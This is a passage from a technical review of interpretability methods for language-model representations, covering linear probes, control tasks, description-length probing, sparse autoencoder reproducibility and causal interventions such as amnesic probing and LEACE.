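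Part of the remaining gap comes from knowing which place or person a name refers to. The average of the vectors for "George" and "Washington" is much the same for everyone and everything with that name. Barenholtz therefore also used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, trained to predict both the words around links to an article and the articles it links to. These vectors matched Llama-2 7B at predicting year of death, and the smaller Pythia-2.8B at predicting coordinates. Only 63 per cent of the historical figures had such a vector, so Barenholtz compared all the methods on those figures alone.

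Barenholtz also distinguished between putting a place in the right country or a person in the right century and getting the order right within that country or century. Llama-2's advantage over static vectors was mostly in the first, and every method was poor at the second, which a detailed map would include.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why word statistics contain so much geography and history. Suppose that how often two words occur together depends on how far apart the things they refer to are in time or space. The paper proves that, under conditions of this kind, a linear probe can recover dates and coordinates from embeddings that fit the statistics, even if the embeddings keep only the main patterns. It also reports that Wikipedia embeddings still placed the months in the right order around a circle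 after the counts of months occurring with other months were deleted, because other words that vary with the seasons were enough to determine the arrangement.

Llama-2 and word vectors both represent place, if that means only that a probe can read it. This weakens the inference from a successful probe to a model of the world that goes beyond associations between words. Changing the representations and checking whether the predictions change gives better evidence for such a model. *More than Correlation* (2023) did this with two earlier language models, and their predictions of a city's country changed.

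A raw-input baseline of this kind tells us where a probe's score should start. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds a ceiling, the best score that anyone could get from the full input. The result is

(probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

the share of the available gap that the probe covers. Selke and Balke's κ has the same form, with the majority accuracy as the floor and perfect accuracy as the ceiling.

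Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several imaginary scientific studies. To weight the results properly, the models had to infer how much the true effects differed between studies. When Garg tested them on a different kind of data, the R² of a probe for the total weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe covered 78 per cent of the distance from floor to ceiling on the original data and 82 per cent on the new data, so the representation was about as good as before and R² fell because the new data were less informative.

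Garg also reanalysed four well-known studies of language models, using a floor computed from the text alone. The studies covered geography, the state of an Othello board, truth and user demographics. Some of their claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others. For real language models, one can only estimate the floor and the ceiling. If the estimated ceiling is too low, the representation looks better than it is.

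### What the probe learned by itself

Researchers can check whether a probe is fitting noise by shuffling the labels and training it again. The retrained probe should do no better than guessing on held-out examples. If it does better, information has probably leaked from the training set to the test set, or the score depends on something other than the attribute.

Shuffling the labels misses a problem that arises when the same inputs recur. In an English text, "the" is always an article and "of" is always a preposition. A probe that can tell which word a vector stands for can memorise each word's usual part of speech and do well on new sentences, even if the model doesn't represent parts of speech. Shuffling the labels one by one breaks the link between a word and its label, so memorising no longer helps. The probe then scores poorly on the shuffled labels, which can wrongly suggest that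 its original score didn't come from memorising.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests whether a probe can succeed by memorising words. In its "control task", each word gets a random label. If "dog" gets label 10, it keeps that label in every sentence of the training and test sets, so only a probe that memorises words can do well. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

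They tried this on the first layer of ELMo, with 45 parts of speech. A linear probe got 97.2 per cent right on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons got 97.3 per cent on the real task and 92.8 per cent on the control task, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe was hardly more accurate, and it could have reached most of its score by memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to ten neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off parts of the probe at random during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

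The simplest probe isn't always the best choice. In finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the best nonlinear probe scored 93.9 per cent and the simplest one 89.0 per cent. Some information about grammar may be stored in a form that the simplest probe can't detect.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured instead how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the vectors for a text, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next block, and so on until they reach the end. With *K* categories and *t*₁ labels in the first block, the total number of bits is

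*t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ p(label | vector),

where the sum runs over all later labels and each probability comes from the probe trained on the blocks before it. A label that the probe gave a probability of one half costs one bit, and one that it gave 1/1,024 costs ten. The total is small if the probe learns quickly from few examples, which happens when the vectors have a simple relationship to the labels.

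Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. Without compression, the labels would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| Vectors from ELMo | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Kilobits, real labels | Kilobits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, before any context | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
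| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate for random labels than for real ones. This makes sense because a random label depends only on the word, while "run" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. But the random labels took nearly twice as many bits to encode, because the probe had to learn them word by word. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probes. Accuracy was higher on the random labels for eight of them, but the real labels had the shorter code for all ten.

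The two methods rank the layers differently. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective on the second layer than on the first (31.4 against 26.0), though slightly less accurate. Voita and Titov found a shorter code for the first layer. Selectivity also rises when a layer makes words harder to identify, even if it represents parts of speech no better, so it is safer to use selectivity to compare probes on the same layer than to compare layers.

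### Probing untrained networks

A probe may also succeed because of the network's design rather than anything the network learned. Researchers usually check for this by training the probe on a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network, and a linear probe still got 96.3 per cent of parts of speech right, compared with 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer. Accuracy alone might therefore suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

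The untrained network uses trained word vectors, and its random layers mix each word's vector with those of its neighbours. A probe can use this mixture to predict that a word after "the" is probably a noun. This makes the untrained network a stronger baseline than the word vectors alone. Comparing it with the trained network shows what the layers above the word vectors have learned.

Description length separated the trained and untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. In one task, the probe had to identify roles such as who did what to whom. Encoding the labels took 381 kilobits with the word vectors (81.1 per cent accuracy), 365 with an untrained network (84.4 per cent) and 212 with ELMo's first layer (91.9 per cent). Training therefore helped much more than the untrained network's random mixing, which gave only a small gain.

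### Length, direction and the number of axes

A linear probe can use a vector's length as well as its direction to predict an attribute. If the vectors for all sentences about storms pointed in the same direction and were longer for worse storms, their projection onto that direction would increase with severity, but their cosine similarity would be the same for every storm because it ignores length.

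To separate the effects of a vector's length and direction, Klubička and Kelleher (2022) replaced each vector with a random one of the same length in *Probing with Noise*, then trained a probe and recorded its AUC. They also ran the test keeping each vector's direction and randomizing its length. They averaged 50 runs for each condition.

A probe that predicted the number of words in a sentence from averaged GloVe word vectors had an AUC of 0.95. The AUC fell to 0.55 when only the vectors' original lengths were kept, and to 0.50 when both length and direction were random. A probe for whether two neighbouring words had been swapped had an AUC of 0.94 with full BERT vectors and 0.56 with their lengths alone, so the lengths held some information about the swap. The lengths held no information about most other attributes, such as whether the subject was singular or plural.

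These effects are small, and making the vectors' lengths random hardly lowered any score. Some of the effects may also come from averaging the word vectors. Word vectors point in different directions and partly cancel out, so longer sentences tend to have shorter average vectors. A vector's length would then reflect the researchers' procedure more than anything GloVe learned. Still, directions clearly hold most of the information that these probes use.

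A probe that uses all the axes doesn't show how many of them hold the attribute. Intrinsic probing looks for the smallest set of axes from which a probe can still predict it. Trying every set is impossible, since there are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose ten axes from 768. A practical method starts with the best single axis and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the probe, stopping when the score on held-out examples no longer rises. This can miss two axes that are useless separately but informative together.

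Klubička and Kelleher cite work by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues and by Durrani and colleagues, who found that a handful of axes is enough to predict most linguistic properties. If the axes were arbitrary, an attribute would normally be spread over hundreds of them, because the ten largest coordinates of a random direction in 768 dimensions account for only about a tenth of its squared length. Finding it in a few suggests that training favoured those axes. But other sets of axes may also be enough to predict the attribute. One can test this by removing the first set and retraining the probe on the rest.

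Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on only the largest few principal components of the activations. As they added components, the probes' ordering of places and dates improved much faster than R², which also depends on the exact values. So a few components are enough to put places and dates in rough order, but the probe needs many more to predict their values in degrees or years.

### Predicting whole lists of features

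Some researchers try to predict hundreds of attributes at once. Psychologists have asked people to list the properties of things, such as "has wings" or "is a bird" for a raven. These lists are called feature norms, and predicting them from embeddings is called property inference. Many studies have taken good predictions as evidence that the embeddings contain the properties.

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) argue that such predictions can succeed because of the shape of the data. The experiments come from *Prediction is not Explanation*, an earlier study by an overlapping team (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025), so the two papers aren't independent evidence. The earlier study used BERT's word vectors from before the first layer and three sets of norms. The McRae norms list 2,526 features for 541 nouns, and the Buchanan norms cover more than 4,400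 words. The Binder norms instead rate about 530 words on 62 scales, such as brightness and taste.

For the two sets of lists, the score combines how many of the probe's ten best guesses are right with how many of the word's features they cover. For a typical noun with 13 features, a score of 0.25 means about three correct guesses. For the ratings, the score is a rank correlation. The probe first reduces each vector to a few dimensions (25 for the McRae norms), then predicts all the features from those.

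| Norms | Real features | Shuffled features | Random numbers | Norms predicted from themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

In the last column, the probe received the norms themselves as input, so it had all the information it needed, but it still scored only 0.27 on the McRae norms. One reason is that 67 per cent of the McRae features each belong to only one noun. If that noun is in the test set, the training set contains no examples of the feature. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the embeddings lack information, and we can't tell from scores on two sets of norms which set the embeddings capture better.

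For the shuffled features, Herasimchyk and colleagues gave each word as many features as before but chose them at random. BERT can't contain these, yet the probe predicted them better than it predicted random numbers. The real features scored at least 2.4 times as high as the shuffled ones in all three cases, so the table doesn't support Abdelhalim and colleagues' statement that the shuffled features scored nearly as well. It does support the narrower point that scoring higher than random numbers is no evidence of meaning.

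In another test, they changed only the categories in the McRae norms, so that a raven might become a fruit, a musical instrument and a building. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They conclude that the method is insensitive to meaning, but most of the score comes from the features they left unchanged, such as the raven's wings and feathers. Scoring the categories separately would be more informative, because it would show whether the probe could predict "is a fruit" once the label was random.

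The researchers replaced each rating in the Binder norms with the difference in length between the word and the name of the scale, so that "ant" and "bright" got 3. The probe predicted these numbers with a correlation of 0.71, almost the same as the 0.74 for real ratings. The scoring method may explain this, because it compares the order of the 62 scales for each word, and scales with long names rank high for nearly every short word. A probe could therefore score well by ignoring the embedding and giving almost the same order every time. Comparing words on one scale at a time, as Grand and colleagues did with their ratings, would remove this advantage.

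Herasimchyk and colleagues also compared each word's ten nearest neighbours in the predicted norms with its neighbours in the real ones. For the Binder norms, the overlap was 56 per cent with real ratings, 30 per cent with the differences in length and 19 per cent with shuffled ratings. They infer that the same things are similar in the embeddings and the norms, but that the probe doesn't show which properties make them similar. If ravens and crows are close in the embedding, a probe can predict all of a raven's features for a crow, including ones that the embedding doesn't represent separately.

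This is a serious objection to reading hundreds of properties off a single score. It applies less to a probe trained on thousands of labelled examples of one attribute, such as latitude, because that attribute can be tested directly and the result compared with what can be predicted from the names alone. Herasimchyk and colleagues tested only BERT's input vectors and two closely related kinds of probe. They argue that the problem comes mainly from the norms and so would affect other models too, but they did not test any.

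## Dimensions found without labels: recovery and recurrence

A probe can find only attributes that someone has thought to label. Other methods produce candidate dimensions for researchers to name later, so they might reveal attributes that nobody expected. But people can find a name for almost any dimension, as the random directions in BERT showed. Researchers therefore use two tests that don't depend on names. They plant known dimensions in artificial data and check whether the method recovers them, or they repeat the analysis with a different random seed, dataset or model and check whether the same dimensions appear again.

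### Variance and independence

Principal component analysis, which orders directions by variance, works well when the inputs differ in only a few ways. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times and the seven days. Differences between hours accounted for 99 per cent of the variance along the first component, and differences between days accounted for 96 per cent of the variance across the next two. Ordinary text varies in many ways, so a component is more likely to mix several attributes.

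When attributes have equal variance, the shape of their distributions can still separate them. Suppose two unrelated yes-or-no attributes each take the value −1 or 1 half the time. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves the variance along each at 1, but the values along the rotated axes are −1.41, 0 and 1.41. Because 0 is the most common, the distribution looks more like a bell curve. The average fourth power of the values is 1 on the original axes, 2 on the rotated ones and 3 for a true Gaussian.

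Independent component analysis usually rescales the data so that the variance is equal in every direction, then looks for the rotation that makes the axes least Gaussian. A sum of independent quantities tends to be more Gaussian than the quantities themselves, so the least Gaussian axes are the best candidates for the separate quantities. In its standard form, the method finds no more components than there are axes, so it can't recover all the features of a network that stores more features than it has axes.

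### Factorising similarities

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, start from a table S of how similar each pair of inputs is. They look for a thin table W, with a row for each input and no negative numbers, such that

S ≈ WWᵀ.

The similarity of two inputs is then the dot product of their rows. Suppose a ladybird has a similarity of 1 with both a cow and a ball, which have a similarity of 0 with each other. Suppose also that the ladybird has a similarity of 2 with itself, and that the cow and the ball each have a self-similarity of 1. Without negative numbers, the cow and the ball can't share a dimension, because that would raise their similarity above 0. With two dimensions, the only solution is cow (1, 0), ball (0, 1) and ladybird (1, 1), apart from the order of the columns.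 One might call the columns "animal" and "round". If negative numbers were allowed, any rotation of these rows would give the same similarities.

The number of dimensions also has to come from the data. Mahner and colleagues hide some of the similarities, fit W to the rest, and choose the number that best predicts the hidden ones. If they hid only a few, the remaining entries would almost determine the hidden ones and the test would select too many dimensions, so they fit each W to a small part of the table. They warn that surplus dimensions can fit noise and still look meaningful.

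They first tested the method on simulated tables built from known dimensions. It recovered the dimensions accurately when each input belonged to only a few of them, and less well when the dimensions overlapped heavily. Moderate noise made little difference. It also estimated the number of dimensions better than two standard methods, the scree test and parallel analysis. The simulations used non-negative dimensions and dot products, as the method assumes, so they don't show how well the method would recover an attribute such as size if a model stored it on a scale from negative to positive.

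Mahner and colleagues then applied the method to seven real datasets, including human similarity judgements, brain recordings, word associations and data from the image model CLIP. They found between 2 and 268 dimensions per dataset. To test stability, they repeated each fit from 30 random starting points. They matched the dimensions of two runs using half of the inputs, then checked on the other half whether the matched dimensions agreed. The average reliability was above 0.82 in every dataset.

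All 30 runs used the same similarities, so this result shows only that the algorithm finds much the same solution each time, not that the dimensions would reappear with new images, new raters or a retrained model. For CLIP, the researchers also had to choose how quickly similarity falls with distance. They took a setting from earlier work, which had favoured it partly because it made such factorisations stable. With this setting, two images at the median distance have a similarity of only 0.04, so the factorisation mostly describes which images are close neighbours.

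The dimensions found in CLIP's representations of 1,854 object images included colour and animacy. The researchers named the dimensions after looking at the images with the highest values, so the names are open to the objection that they were chosen in hindsight. A column of W also needn't match any straight direction in CLIP's space, because of the way similarity depends on distance. The column orders the images, but only a probe could show whether a weighted sum of CLIP's activations gives the same order.

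Ratings not used in the factorisation are better evidence. The method produced dimensions from 2.4 million word associations, and these predicted people's ratings of words on nine scales, with correlations from 0.59 for familiarity to 0.84 for pleasantness. The predictions used all the dimensions together, so an individual dimension may not match any of the scales.

Good predictions don't settle how many dimensions there are. In one test, people saw three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. Mahner and colleagues predicted 63.97 per cent of held-out choices with 35 dimensions, and an earlier model predicted 64.12 per cent with 66. People's own consistency on repeated triplets was 67.67 per cent. The difference of 0.15 points between the models does little to show whether the 66 dimensions are "the" dimensions of human similarity judgements.

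### Sparse autoencoders as factorisations

A sparse autoencoder factorises the activations themselves. If each row of H is the activation vector for one input, the approximation is

H ≈ ZD,

apart from a constant vector added to every row. Each row of D is a direction, and D as a whole is the dictionary. Each row of Z holds one input's codes, which give the amount of each direction to add. This has the same form as the factorisation of film ratings, but the dictionary usually has many more directions than the space has axes, and nearly all of an input's codes are zero. A direction together with its codes is usually called a feature or a latent.

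In the standard version, which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compare with several others, training minimises

Σᵢ ‖**h**ᵢ − **b** − Σⱼ *z*ᵢⱼ**d**ⱼ‖² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ *z*ᵢⱼ, where *z*ᵢⱼ = max(0, **e**ⱼ·**h**ᵢ + *c*ⱼ).

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second penalises large codes, and λ sets the balance between the two. The formula for *z*ᵢⱼ is the encoder, which computes the codes for any new activation in one step. The directions **d**ⱼ must have length one; otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the codes and lengthening the directions.

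The penalty helps determine which dictionary is learned. Suppose the activation is (1, 0). A dictionary containing that direction can reconstruct it with a single code of 1. A dictionary containing (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87) instead can reconstruct it by adding the two, but the codes then sum to 2, so the penalty is larger. If many inputs have activations along (1, 0), training will tend to favour the first dictionary.

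Newer types control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps only the *k* largest codes for each input, and BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka autoencoders nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

### Planting features and looking for them

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether autoencoders that reconstruct activations well from only a few active codes have found the right directions. The test used artificial activations, each a sum of about 20 directions drawn from 3,200 random ones in a space with 100 axes. The autoencoders had the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

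When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with a learned direction. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. In a more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones.

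This test is hard because random directions in 100 dimensions overlap. Their cosine similarity is typically about ±0.1, so 20 active features shift the measured strength of any other feature by about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45, nearly half the strength of an active feature. With 80 active features and the 2,304 dimensions of the language model Gemma 2 2B, the same calculation gives 0.19, so real activations may be easier to decompose, if they are sums of this kind at all. Still, TopK's near-perfect score in the first version shows that the directions could be recovered. A user who saw only the explained variance of the other three types wouldn't have known that they had failed.

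Studies score recovery in different ways. Korznikov and colleagues matched each planted direction to the most similar learned one, so one learned direction can count for several planted ones. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) pairs them one to one and averages the cosine similarities, and separately reports how many learned features track different planted ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also checks whether a feature is active on the same inputs as its planted counterpart, since an encoder can get a feature's activations wrong even when the dictionary contains its direction. It then uses the synthetic data to test the benchmarks themselves, by checking whether autoencoders with better recovery get higher scores.

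### Training again from another seed

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, but researchers can check whether an autoencoder finds the same features when it is trained again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They paired the features one to one, once by their encoder directions and once by their dictionary directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Such a match would almost never occur by chance in hundreds of dimensions, although the two directions can still be up to about 45 degrees apart.

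In Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 features. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the figure was 30 per cent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a run's features appeared in no other run.

Many of the unshared features had clear descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and was active on characters inside longer words. So another run may not find a feature even if it is readable, and any single run probably misses some readable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a full list of the features the model uses.

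Gerasimov and colleagues replied with a larger experiment on GPT-2. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each and measured how often each feature of one run reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of them. About 52 per cent of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95 per cent of runs) and 10 per cent were unstable (reappearing in at most 5 per cent). Removing unstable features damaged reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. Descriptions of unstable features also mentioned substrings more often than those of stable features (38.9 against 11.3 per cent).

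The amount of training data matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on up to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million, using the same two-sided matching as Paulo and Belrose.

| Study | Model and autoencoder | What changed | Features that returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, TopK | Seed | 42% |
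| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, TopK | Seed | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, TopK | Seed | 75% on average |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 5 or 500 million tokens | 2% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 50 or 500 million tokens | 29% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 50 or 500 million tokens | 47% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable. Gerasimov and colleagues matched only dictionary directions and used smaller dictionaries, which Paulo and Belrose found overlap more. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, two of the three example pairs have the same index in both dictionaries. That is very unlikely to happen by chance, so the runs probably started from the same random values. If they did, independent runs might agree even less.

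The similarity factorisation's 0.82 is an average reliability, not the share of dimensions above a threshold. It also comes from fits with at most a few hundred dimensions, which allow fewer alternative solutions. So the comparison with sparse autoencoders doesn't establish that one method is better at finding what a model represents, but it does show that dimensions can be repeatable despite random starting values.

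Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features span similar subspaces in different runs, and they suggest that each run finds different directions within the same region. They showed that this can happen by planting 80 ordinary features and 20 features that all lay in one plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because a plane can be divided into directions in many equally good ways. This may explain some of the instability in GPT-2. But the subspaces in GPT-2 have an effective dimension equal to about 60 per cent of the model's 768 dimensions, so finding the same subspace again is weak evidence about any particular attribute.

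With longer training, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent, even with 10 billion tokens. The standard autoencoder was much steadier than TopK, with only 0.3 per cent unstable features at a similar sparsity, but it explained less of the variance (83 against 89 per cent). Features can also recur for the wrong reason, because every run uses the same penalty. For example, the penalty can favour a single feature for the word "lion" over separate features for "lion" and "starts with L". The more general "starts with L" feature then has gaps, which could recur in every run.

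Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features were stable, but automatically written descriptions of them could still score well. Testing for recurrence therefore revealed a failure that the description scores would not have shown.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

If a dictionary contains the right dimensions, it should make properties easier to predict. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline was on the front page. They trained probes on up to 128 autoencoder features and compared them with five ordinary methods applied to the activations. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best method, once with the autoencoder probes among the options and once without, and tested each choice on new examples.

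With plenty of data, the autoencoder probes scored highest in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. They did not improve results on average when there were few examples, when one answer was much more common, or when some training labels were wrong. They also often did worse than logistic regression on altered inputs, such as text in another language.

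Autoencoder codes are computed from the activations, so they can't add information, but they can make existing information easier to find. If the dictionary had a clean feature for each property, a handful of labelled examples should have been enough to pick it out, and the autoencoder probes should have performed best when data were scarce. They didn't, which suggests that the dictionaries lacked clean features for many of these properties. This result doesn't rule out other uses for autoencoders, such as suggesting properties that nobody had thought to label.

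Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with baselines that could learn less. They froze the encoder or the dictionary at random values, or required each dictionary direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On real activations, these baselines scored close to the fully trained autoencoders in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), in predicting concepts from single features (0.69 against 0.72) and in editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

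A restricted direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start, far more than chance would give in 2,304 dimensions. But if two runs each turned a direction this far towards the same feature, the two directions would typically have a similarity of only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, too low to count as shared. Dictionaries can therefore score well on benchmarks even if few of their directions recur between runs. Korznikov and colleagues also noticed that ordinary dictionary directions stay close to their random starts during training, which may be one reason why different seeds give different features.

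Ghosh and colleagues' results agree. They used SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. With only 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the level reached with 500 million, and several other scores rose or fell without a clear pattern. But the features changed greatly over the same range.

### Attributes that need a plane

Some features that look unrelated may be parts of one attribute. To reconstruct points on a circle, an autoencoder needs several directions in the same plane, and the sparsity penalty favours giving each common point its own direction. The dictionary may therefore contain separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on. Looking at these one by one wouldn't reveal that the days form a circle.

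*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* recovers features that are spread across several dictionary directions. It groups directions with high cosine similarity, reconstructs the activations from one group at a time, and plots the reconstructions on their principal components. In GPT-2, this produced circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In each case, the first component mostly measured the strength of the activation, and the circle appeared in later components.

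A two-dimensional cloud of points can represent two separate attributes, such as latitude and longitude when they vary independently, rather than one attribute that needs two dimensions. The study therefore counts a feature as two-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. Real data rarely meet this condition exactly, so the researchers scored 1,000 groups by how nearly they met it. The groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The researchers had already spotted these three by eye, and they couldn't explain why they had found so few other groups with a clear meaning.

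Gupta and colleagues found that the days behave like seven separate states, which weakens the idea of a continuous circle, but the plane remains useful. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", less certainty moved the activation towards the centre, along the line for one of the two days. The angle identifies the day, and the distance from the centre reflects how certain the day is. The direction for clock time lies at 88 degrees to this plane.

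The circle in Mistral 7B also appeared at more than one layer. The researchers used dictionary features at layer 8 to find its plane, then moved a day's activation to another day's position in that plane. They measured the original answer's score minus the score of the answer for the new day, so a lower number means a stronger shift toward the new answer. At layer 8, the average difference was −2.01 for this plane and −2.58 for one found by a probe with labelled days. At layer 6, the same two planes gave −2.32 and 0.03 respectively. In this test, the plane found without labels worked better outside the layer where it was fitted.

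Finding a circle doesn't show that a model can use it for a particular task. Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is", and Llama 3 8B solved 29. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only 8.

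## Changing a dimension and watching the output

GPT-2 arranges the weekdays in a circle but can hardly do arithmetic with them, so a model may not use even a clear pattern for a given task. To find out whether a model uses a dimension, researchers change an input's position along that dimension partway through the computation, let the later layers run as usual, and measure how the output changes.

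### Three ways to change a vector

Let **h** be an activation vector and **v** a unit vector along the direction being tested. The table shows the three main interventions applied to the mouse from the first section, with **h** = (3, 0) and **v** = (0.6, 0.8), the size direction.

| Intervention | New vector | Mouse moves to | Its size projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing the direction | **h** − (**v**·**h**)**v** | (1.92, −1.44) | 0 |
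| Adding α = 2 along it | **h** + α**v** | (4.2, 1.6) | 3.8 |
| Swapping in the horse's value | **h** + (**v**·**h**′ − **v**·**h**)**v** | (5.04, 2.72) | 5.2 |

In all three cases, the part of the vector at right angles to **v** stays the same. Erasing tests whether the model's output depends on the direction. Adding, usually called steering, tests whether moving along the direction changes the output as expected. Swapping tests the most specific prediction. If the model uses this direction for size and nothing else, then after the swap it should answer questions about the mouse's size as if the mouse were a horse, and answer all other questions as before.

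Setting a projection to zero doesn't always remove the property. The mouse's projection on the size dimension is 1.8, so a projection of 0 represents an animal smaller than a mouse rather than one with no size. Researchers therefore often replace the projection with its average over many inputs.

### Erasing grammar from BERT

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used erasure to distinguish the information a probe can extract from the information a model uses. It erased each of six properties that linear probes can predict from BERT's final vectors, and measured how well BERT could still predict words. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any erasure was 94 per cent.

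Erasing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often read the property from what remains. The researchers therefore used iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, and trained another probe on the rest, repeating this until a probe's accuracy was at most one percentage point higher than that of always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

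| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
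| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but erasing the boundaries did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words it could see. This is the study's clearest evidence that a readable property may go unused, at least by the output layer. BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, erasing phrase ends lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent.

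Elazar and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the effect of erasing it, but they tested only six properties, so this evidence is weak. The result for grammatical relations is also weak, because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors did nearly as much damage as erasing the relations.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests with more economical methods. Mean projection removes one direction per category, running from the average of all other categories to the average of that one. The other method, which *LEACE* (2023) introduced, replaces **h** by

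**h** − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (**h** − **μ**),

where **μ** is the average activation and Σ the covariance matrix. Reading from right to left, the formula rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction, uses the projection P to pick out the directions in which the categories' averages differ, and undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result gives every category the same average, with the smallest possible squared change to the activations. A linear probe trained in the usual way can then do no better than a constant guess. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that simple erasure with a steering vector is the same as this method when the activations have mean zero and equal, uncorrelated variances.

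In the table, each cell gives BERT's word accuracy after erasing the property, followed by its accuracy after removing as many random directions.

| Property | Iterative projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
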